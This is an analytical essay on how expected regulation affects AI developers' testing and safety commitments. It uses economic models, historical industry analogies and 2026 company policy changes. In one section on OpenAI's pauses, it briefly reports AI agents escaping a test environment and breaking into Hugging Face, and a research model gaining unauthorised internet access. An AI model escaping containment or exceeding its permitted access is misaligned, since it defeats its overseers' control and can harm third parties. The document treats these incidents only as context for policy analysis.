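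How a government plans to award licences can affect whether developers cut their testing before the rule takes effect. Suppose a developer's future profits are worth 200 with a licence and 50 without one, and only the most advanced developers will get licences. If it tests carefully, it has a 50 percent chance of a licence and no risk of an accident, so its expected profit is 125. If it cuts its tests, it has a 10 percent chance of an accident that destroys the company, but if it avoids one, its chance of a licence rises to 70 percent. Its expected profit is then 139.5, so it does better by cutting its tests. Now suppose the government instead licenses every developer that meets a fixed standard, and this developer has a 90 percent chance of meeting it with either approach if it avoids an accident. Careful testing then gives the higher expected profit, 185 compared with 166.5.

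Bonnie Herzog, a Wells Fargo analyst, wrote that the cost and complexity of complying with the e-cigarette rule "overwhelmingly favor big tobacco", according to CSP Daily News' *Deeming ‘Freeze Date’ Passes*. Reynolds, which made the top-selling brand, launched nothing new in the summer of the cut-off, according to Fortune, while many smaller companies rushed to launch products. A market leader that can afford the approval process needs an exemption less. This suggests that in AI, developers just below the top group would face the most pressure to cut tests, because they might lose their place for good.

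A company that is ahead may also have more influence over the rules. Officials who know little about a new technology tend to consult the companies that lead it. Herzog credited the tobacco company Altria with helping to persuade the FDA not to enforce a labelling restriction against one of its cigar brands. In AI, the six companies that signed the White House's joint commitment will probably have more say than others in what the commitment's audits and controls mean in practice. A developer that wants to be in such a group has a reason to build a model that officials cannot ignore, even if it expects no exemption.

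Expected regulation can also give developers a reason to wait. Stern found that first reviews were slow for new kinds of medical device, and an AI developer that expects the same may prefer to let a competitor go first. A regulator could also choose whom to consult based on safety records, which would reward a company for testing longer.

### Doubt about whether the rule will come

Rushing costs money, and the exemption is worth nothing if the rule never takes effect. Suppose a review would cost a developer $200 million, including lost sales, and finishing early enough to avoid it would cost $60 million in overtime and repairs. Rushing makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the rule has at least a 30 percent chance of taking effect on time. The e-cigarette makers faced a final rule that was three months from taking effect, although the industry was still trying to delay it. AI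 developers in the United States, by contrast, face three federal bills that Congress has not passed.

Europe's postponement has made start dates less believable there too. Companies that finished preparing for August 2026 spent money earlier than necessary, while those that waited gained 16 months. Technical standards were a major difficulty, according to Orrick, and could be again before December 2027. A company that expects another delay has less reason to rush out a recruitment tool by the deadline, but also less reason to start making it comply.

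Doubt about whether a rule will take effect keeps a company from hurrying only if hurrying has no other benefit. Even a bill that never had more than a 57 percent chance of passing seems to have moved oil prices, because producers lose almost nothing by selling a barrel a little sooner. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to beat its rivals to market would do most of the hurrying anyway, so even a small chance that an early release would be exempt could decide whether it skips the last month of tests.

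## Safer conduct in advance of rules

An approaching rule can also make a company more careful before the rule takes effect. The American coal plants that faced sulphur limits from 1995 began buying cleaner coal in 1991. Companies may act early because compliance is cheaper when they plan for it, because restraint might make a law milder or unnecessary, or because they expect the rule to apply to their competitors too.

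### Reasons to act early

Safeguards usually cost less when engineers design them in than when they add them later. Suppose a bill would require certain shutdown controls, which a developer can build into its next model for $20 million or add after the law passes for $100 million. Building them now makes financial sense if the law has more than a 20 percent chance of passing. If the controls have only an even chance of matching the final text, that threshold rises to 40 percent. A vague bill therefore produces less early compliance than a detailed one that is equally likely to pass. Early compliance also uses cash, so it can slightly raise a company's financial risk while lowering its accident risk.

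Acting early can also help a company shape the law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the aluminium producer Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level and testified in favour of compulsory climate legislation. An Alcoa executive said it was particularly important that the law take past progress into account when allocating emission permits. Similarly, an AI developer that already pays for outside audits might support a law that requires them. The drug makers that limited their price rises in 1993 wanted instead to make a law look unnecessary.

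A rule that covers every developer also makes a careful one less likely to lose customers. A developer that tests for six months while its rivals test for one may lose customers to them. If it expects a law to require six months of testing from every developer next year, it can hire testers now, expecting that its rivals will soon have to do the same. But until the law takes effect, a developer that tests for longer still risks losing customers, so the expected law is a better reason to prepare for longer tests than to start them straight away.

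### Cutting pollution to head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models an industry that cleans up voluntarily to prevent a law. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to campaign for stricter rules. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the firms make and sell their products.

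Because campaigning is expensive, the public may accept less than a law would give it. Suppose a campaign would cost $30 million and win a cut in pollution worth $100 million to the public. Firms could then prevent the campaign by offering a cut worth a little over $70 million. If a campaign cost more than $100 million, firms could safely do nothing. Firms have to offer more as campaigning gets cheaper, but when it is very cheap, they may decide that a law is coming anyway, offer nothing and spend their money on lobbying.

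A voluntary cut also changes how hard each side lobbies in a campaign. The public lobbies less because it has less left to gain, while firms lobby harder because each further cut costs more than the last. Even so, Maxwell and colleagues show that the total cut after a campaign is usually larger if firms have already made a voluntary one. Firms therefore have to offer somewhat more than $70 million, which leaves the public better off than if it had campaigned against an industry that had done nothing. This result holds only if neither side's lobbying much affects how well the other's works. The public's gain also includes the money it saves by not campaigning, so there may still be more pollution than under a law.

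If voluntary restraint keeps a law from passing, every firm benefits, so each would prefer that its competitors do the restraining. Firms therefore restrain themselves more if they can agree on a common standard. This is a reason to let AI developers coordinate on safety, as six of them did in their joint commitment at the White House. However, companies that are allowed to agree on testing may be tempted to agree on prices too.

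To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues examined releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate. American factories had to start reporting these releases in 1987, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. Publishing them should have made campaigning easier and so encouraged companies to release less. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the same chemicals voluntarily. Over the next three years, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that factories had to report.

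These figures are consistent with the theory, but other explanations fit too. There are no figures from before 1987, so releases may already have been falling. States with many conservationists may also have had newer factories. Publicity can also hurt a company even if no law follows. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. The same research found that those with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than their competitors. Investors may have feared regulation or lawsuits, or learned that some factories were wasteful. The evidence that public pressure reduced pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that companies were responding to expected laws.

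### A pledge without penalties

The chemical industry also made a collective promise. Its American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress without required outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

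In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. In two of the four main comparisons, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In the other two, which allow for permanent differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. Those two depend on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so they are weak evidence about the founding members. None of the four suggests that the programme made its members improve faster.

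King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection, because a member could point to the programme after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Outsiders also found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier by comparison with non-members. The study measures only toxic releases, so it could miss progress on worker safety or emergency planning.

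This result is compatible with the research on the 17 chemicals. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. A threat of regulation would have affected both members and non-members, so it could have reduced pollution throughout the industry even if the pledge had no effect.

The inspection body that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island was more successful, and King and Lenox attribute this partly to the government regulator behind it. The body twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The AI companies' joint commitment falls between these two examples. It calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not, but no regulator can punish a company that breaks it.

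### How AI companies have treated their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 items and gives each company a point for every item it had publicly shown that it met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero there.

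Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own. High scores don't prove that the commitments worked, since a company may have already been testing its models in 2022 and continued. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60 percent, but they include the largest developers, which already had the most safety work to publish.

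The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary in a narrower sense, because developers that don't sign it must still comply with the AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers can sign the code to demonstrate compliance, and that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. The Act's duties began that month, so a signature shows how a company chose to meet an existing law and is weak evidence of restraint in the hope of avoiding one. But any extra work that signatories did in the first year, before the Commission could impose fines, was a response to expected enforcement.

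Most of the leading developers wrote their safety frameworks well before California required them to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers had published them voluntarily since 2023, and several added sections in 2025 on dangers such as harmful manipulation. California's governor signed SB 53, the law that made this existing practice compulsory, on 29 September 2025. Developers may have written the early frameworks partly because they expected regulation, but governments were also asking for them directly, and the models were becoming more dangerous.

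The evidence of preparation for SB 53 itself is clearer. Anthropic introduced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a few weeks before the law took effect. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, notes that the framework commits Anthropic, in almost the same words as the law, to explaining any important change within 30 days. This is an anticipation effect on a document, and it does not show whether Anthropic tested its models any differently.

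Zhu also compared 12 pairs of successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not clearly announce 64 percent of the important changes, though the figure falls to 30 percent if vague announcements count. They were more likely to leave a weakening unannounced than a strengthening. An AI model did the initial classification, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The revisions also come from different years, so the 75 percent figure does not show whether SB 53 sped up or slowed the weakening.

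SB 53 may make developers hesitate to weaken their safety promises, because they have to explain changes publicly. But it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, without setting a minimum standard for testing. Suppose a developer has voluntarily promised three months of testing but usually does two. Once it expects a fine for breaking the promise, it can either test for an extra month or rewrite the promise as "appropriate testing", which is cheaper. Expected enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

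Developers still relaxed their policies after the law took effect. In March, shortly after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that competition was leading AI companies to weaken their safeguards. In the same article, the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent critic of the companies, said he saw signs that regulation might soon be possible. If developers also expected regulation, that expectation did not outweigh the pressure from their rivals.

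### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, so the pauses could have been an attempt to head off a strict law.

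But each pause also followed an incident. The first came after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. The second, in September, came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company that does not know how its agents got out has good reason to stop even if it expects no new law, because another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. OpenAI's later changes also fit this explanation. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, which addresses the fault behind the second pause.

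The July attack also made regulation more likely, and the House "kill switch" bill followed soon afterwards. By Maxwell and colleagues' reasoning, an alarming accident makes it easier to campaign for a law, so we would expect companies to show more voluntary restraint. The attack could have led to the August pause by making OpenAI worry about its agents, about Congress, or about both, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

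A comparison with developers that faced the same bills but had no incident would help, if there were enough of them. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that within a few weeks that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. The British institute is the most useful comparison because it is a government body that the American bills would not regulate. If it also suspended similar work, that would suggest that such a failure can cause a pause without the threat of a law. OpenAI's internal messages would be better evidence, as the e-cigarette makers' accounts of their abandoned schedules were. Without either kind of evidence, the pauses show that a leading developer will stop work after a serious failure, but only weakly support the claim that expected regulation makes developers more careful.

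### When an expected rule lets a developer do less

An expected safety rule can also reduce a company's safety effort if the rule applies to a different company. For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak safety requirement that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no requirement.

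In their model, the government first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the AI model, and finally the adapter decides how much safety to add. Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

For a small example, let d be the safety level the developer reaches and S the level of the finished product. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals S, and the companies split it equally. The cost of safety rises with the square of the amount each company adds:

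developer's profit = S/2 − d²

adapter's profit = S/2 − (S − d)²

Without a rule, the adapter adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer has done, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer knows this and also adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
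|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the finished product only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the finished product only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe, although the product was already safer than that. It guarantees that the adapter will bring the product up to 0.40 even if the developer contributes nothing. If the developer stops its safety work, its half of the revenue falls slightly, but it saves the whole cost of that work and comes out ahead. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A lower one has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it, and a higher one makes the product safer, though it may leave the adapter with almost no profit.

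In the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants have to inspect the ingredients.

In this model, safety falls only because the developer anticipates the rule. If the government announced the 0.40 minimum after the developer had finished its work, the developer would already have contributed 0.25, the adapter would add its usual 0.25, and the product's safety would still reach 0.50.

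Uncertainty about the rule can make the result worse, because a bill that everyone expects to pass could do more damage if it fails than if it passes. Suppose the developer has to decide before it knows whether the 0.40 minimum will become law. With the same equal split, it keeps contributing 0.25 unless it thinks the chance is above 80 percent. At 90 percent, it contributes only 0.025. The product then reaches 0.40 if the law passes but only 0.275 if it doesn't, because the adapter doesn't have to make up the difference.

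### How a rule can help both companies

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. With a minimum for each company, safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies could have made the same investments without a law, but neither could trust the other to do so. If the developer alone raised its contribution to 0.50, the adapter would still add only 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The adapter's profit would rise to 0.31, but the developer's would fall to 0.125. A binding rule prevents the adapter from profiting from the developer's effort without adding more itself. Laufer and colleagues therefore call regulation a *commitment device*, and suggest that this may be why some companies ask for it.

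The paper proves that some weak minimum for the adapter reduces safety whenever the two companies share the revenue and their costs take this form, and that some pair of slightly higher minimums benefits both companies. It finds the same two effects in simulations where the companies also choose how capable to make the product. How much safety falls is less certain. In the paper's worked case, which lets the companies renegotiate the revenue split, a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

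The model applies best to faults that customers notice, because it assumes that safety earns revenue. A hospital might pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes in its notes, but it has little reason to pay more for software that is harder to use in an attack on another hospital. If customers paid nothing for protection against such attacks, neither company in the model would provide any without a law, so a weak rule would have no voluntary effort to displace. The backfire is therefore less of a worry for harm to outsiders than for ordinary product faults, except where developers protect outsiders for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits.

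### A rival model without the backfire

Tsoy (2026) models a similar problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and finds that minimum safety levels never reduce investment in safety. In the model, one provider supplies several competing firms. The provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and decide how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money, and more training data makes accidents rarer.

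The main difference is how the firms respond to what they receive. Laufer and colleagues' adapter adds the same amount of safety work however much the developer has done, unless a law forces it to do more. Tsoy's firms aim for a particular total. A firm that wants a model with the equivalent of 50,000 safety examples adds 30,000 if the provider has supplied 20,000, and 40,000 if the provider has supplied only 10,000. Since the firms already make up for what the provider leaves out, a law that forces them to do so gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. If the provider has supplied 20,000, a legal minimum of 40,000 for the total changes nothing, and a minimum of 60,000 makes the firm add another 10,000 without reducing what the provider supplies.

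The timing of the negotiations probably matters too. Tsoy's provider sets its fees after investing, so it can charge more for a safer model. Laufer and colleagues' developer agrees its share beforehand and keeps it even if it then does very little. Companies that rent access to a finished model are closer to Tsoy's case, while partnerships that divide the revenue before anyone has trained the model are closer to Laufer and colleagues' case.

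In both models, a moderate duty on the original developer can increase safety and benefit the industry. In Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of what that work is worth to its customers. The provider and its customers could all gain from a higher standard, but separate negotiations over fees do not produce one. A very strict standard could reduce profits so far that firms stop using AI models or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result supports rules against everyday errors more than rules against disasters.

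In both models, it matters who expects to be regulated. The California, New York and Illinois laws place their duties on frontier developers, so they do not leave the adapter as the only company that has to act. In Europe, the requirements for high-risk systems fall mainly on the company that sells the finished product, but the developers of general-purpose models have duties of their own. A developer might still do no more than those duties require if it expects its customers to handle the rest from December 2027. Laufer stresses that the backfire model does not measure the effect of any existing law. To find out whether European developers are cutting back in this way, researchers would need to know how much safety work each company did before and after the high-risk rules became likely, and few companies publish that information.

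## AI companies that ask to be regulated

Some of the companies that frontier AI laws would bind have publicly asked for them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a company has a selfish reason to do so, because a binding rule stops its business partner from free-riding on its safety efforts. But asking takes little effort, and a company can ask for a rule that it expects never to arrive or that would barely affect it. To judge what the requests mean for accident risk, we have to compare them with how the companies responded to actual bills and handled their own AI models.

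### OpenAI's changing position

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. OpenAI was less supportive of later proposals. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans from large developers and let the state sue them over serious harm. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that frontier AI safety was a matter for federal law. In March 2025, the company asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later, Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a release, which is roughly what a licensing agency would do.

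The letter about SB 1047 is consistent with the 2023 testimony, because a company can want one federal law instead of fifty state ones. Altman's 2025 rejection of federal approvals is much harder to reconcile with that testimony. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but anyone who used his testimony to predict what OpenAI would accept two years later would have been wrong. In 2026, OpenAI also supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability for many disasters.

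### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic has usually asked for more regulation. In 2024 it first pressed for weaker enforcement in California's SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a Senate proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. In 2026 it published a framework asking Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposed any federal override of state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

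On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. The last column below gives the principles that Amodei published six weeks after the leak.

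| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Licensed evaluators | Evaluators who register and certify themselves; developers may pay them | The government or licensed evaluators, plus outside evaluators working inside the company |
| Power to stop a model | The government may block or delay a release | A federal court may block a model that poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The government or evaluators may block both releases and internal training |
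| State laws | Congress may override them only on specific functions, and only with a strong federal law | Congress overrides state frontier AI laws, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | States may go further than federal law in most areas |

Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the government or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research, and finds the two mostly similar in how they override state law.

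Anthropic first described the draft bill as its policy and then, after criticism, as partly a mistake, although its explanations could all be true. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's framework and that Congress should act on them. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the language on state law. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the text.

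### Two proposals to limit capability

One principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) is a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to set this period at 60 to 90 days at first. He also announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers keep people in charge by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence"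 than surrender human control, and that every leading developer should make the same commitment. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a developer could stay under the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

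The disagreement may be sincere, but it also postpones any limit. OpenAI's proposal would constrain the company little for now, because it applies to future systems and depends on other developers agreeing. Anthropic's voluntary wait constrains it immediately, but is less than a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

### Four possible motives

A company can sincerely ask for a rule that it does not yet follow. Suppose two developers can each test for six months or one. If both test for six, each earns $10 billion a year. If both test for one, each earns $8 billion, because accidents are more common. If only one tests for six months, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $12 billion. Each developer earns more by testing for one month, whatever the other does, so both do so and earn $8 billion. A law requiring six months would raise each developer's earnings by $2 billion,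 so both would want it, but they would still test for only one month until it took effect.

Other motives predict different behaviour.

| Why a company might ask for rules | What it would then do |
|---|---|
| To escape a race | Support strict rules that bind every leading developer, even if it takes little extra care before they start |
| To burden its rivals | Prefer rules that it already meets, or limits that preserve its lead |
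| To get weak rules or override strict ones | Praise regulation in general, oppose demanding bills and offer milder replacements |
| To justify continuing | Ask for rules often, make few sacrifices alone and do little to get a strict law passed |

Anthropic's proposals do not fit well with the idea that it wants to crush small competitors. According to Quartz, its June framework would cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have similar revenue thresholds, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these spare them the cost of compliance.

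An equal limit on everyone's progress would keep Anthropic ahead of its large rivals. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. But a wish to stay ahead would not lead Anthropic to delay its own work while its rivals continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

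The leaked draft is the best evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept weak rules. Anthropic expected only a few congressional offices to read it, so it could not have been written to impress the public. The company may still have wanted stronger rules, a defence Amodei has used before. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible".

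If political limits explain a company's modest requests, it should ask for more when stricter laws become possible. Anthropic did so in June. By October, after a summer of accidents involving AI agents, stricter laws looked even more likely, but its draft was weaker than a bill introduced in July. The principles that Amodei published in November asked for more again. They followed both the backlash and the Democrats' victory in the midterms, so either public pressure or a more favourable Congress could explain them.

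A company's response to bills it did not write is also evidence of its motives. The Massachusetts Senate has considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the disagreement among the companies. Independent evaluation is central to Anthropic's framework, so support for such a bill would be consistent with wanting to bind the whole industry. In October, disagreements with Anthropic held up a bipartisan Senate bill, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). We can't tell which motive that dispute supports without knowing whether Anthropic found the bill too strict or too weak.

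A company may have several motives for asking to be regulated, and its engineers, lobbyists and investors may have different ones. Accident risk depends more on what the company does than on its motives. A cynical company that delays a dangerous model by six weeks protects the public more than a sincere one that releases it on schedule.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outpaced the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without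 adequate safeguards, with an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same danger level without equivalent protection.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In two situations, it still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

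| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
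| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under these promises, Anthropic has no obligation to delay if it is level with a competitor whose safeguards are poor. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only months apart, so this may be the most common situation in the race.

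Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. As an example of this last problem, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

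A lack of regulation was one reason Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions, but not the only one. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

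Expecting government action made it easier for Anthropic to make its original promise to pause. Anthropic explains that in 2023 it already thought one company might be unable to provide some later safeguards alone, but it hoped governments would see the danger and help coordinate those safeguards by the time they were needed. It withdrew the promise when it no longer expected governments to act soon. This is the opposite of moral hazard, because the company promised more caution when it expected help from the state.

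California's SB 53, in force for eight weeks by then, may also have influenced the revision, because the law enforces the frameworks developers publish and so gives them a reason to promise less. But there is no direct evidence that it did. Anthropic already had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and did not cite the law as a reason for the revision.

The new wording also does not show that Anthropic became less careful. The company changed the policy in February, before its models reached the higher levels at which it expected the old promise to be hardest to keep. In November, without that promise in place, it delayed training its next model.

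### "We will stop when everyone must"

A company could use the prospect of regulation to justify going on with work that it considers dangerous. The argument has three premises:

1. If one company stops, its rivals will continue and the public will be little safer.

2. Only a government can make every company stop.

3. The government will act in time.

The company concludes that it may continue until the government acts. If the government never does, nobody stops.

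Anthropic defends the first premise in its 2026 policy. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. Suppose four equally careless developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If one stops and the others do not speed up, the yearly risk falls from 4 points to 3. If the others hire its staff and win its customers, the risk could fall by less or not at all.

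The premise that one company's restraint achieves little is weaker when that company is in the lead, because rivals learn from the leader and hurry to catch up. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks a leader is also better placed to spread good safety practices. Anthropic's policy of delaying a dangerous model when it has a clear lead also implies that one company's restraint is sometimes worthwhile.

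The second premise is only partly true. Developers can agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law may prohibit some of these agreements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that some forms of coordination would therefore need government support. A company can also partly restrain itself alone, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists other voluntary steps, including moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and pausing the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. These steps contradict the strongest version of the argument, in which a company accepts no delay until the law binds everyone.

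A company that stopped alone might also help to bring about the law. Critics of the leading developers have proposed that these companies "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). If a leading company closed a profitable project because it was too dangerous, legislators would probably take the danger more seriously. In the example with four developers, suppose a law would cut the total risk from 4 points a year to 1 for five years, a saving of 15 points. If a one-year pause raised the chance of that law by 10 percentage points, its political effect would reduce expected risk by 1.5 points, more than the 1 point saved by the pause itself. Nobody knows how large the political effect would be, and a pause might instead reassure legislators that companies can restrain themselves.

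In February, Anthropic complained that the government was moving slowly and gave this as a reason not to bind itself, so it was not relying on the third premise. But a company can decide not to bind itself whether it expects a law soon or no law at all. It can argue that stopping alone is unnecessary if a law is coming soon and useless if none is coming. If it would continue either way, its expectation of regulation does not affect its behaviour, and its decision rests entirely on the first premise.

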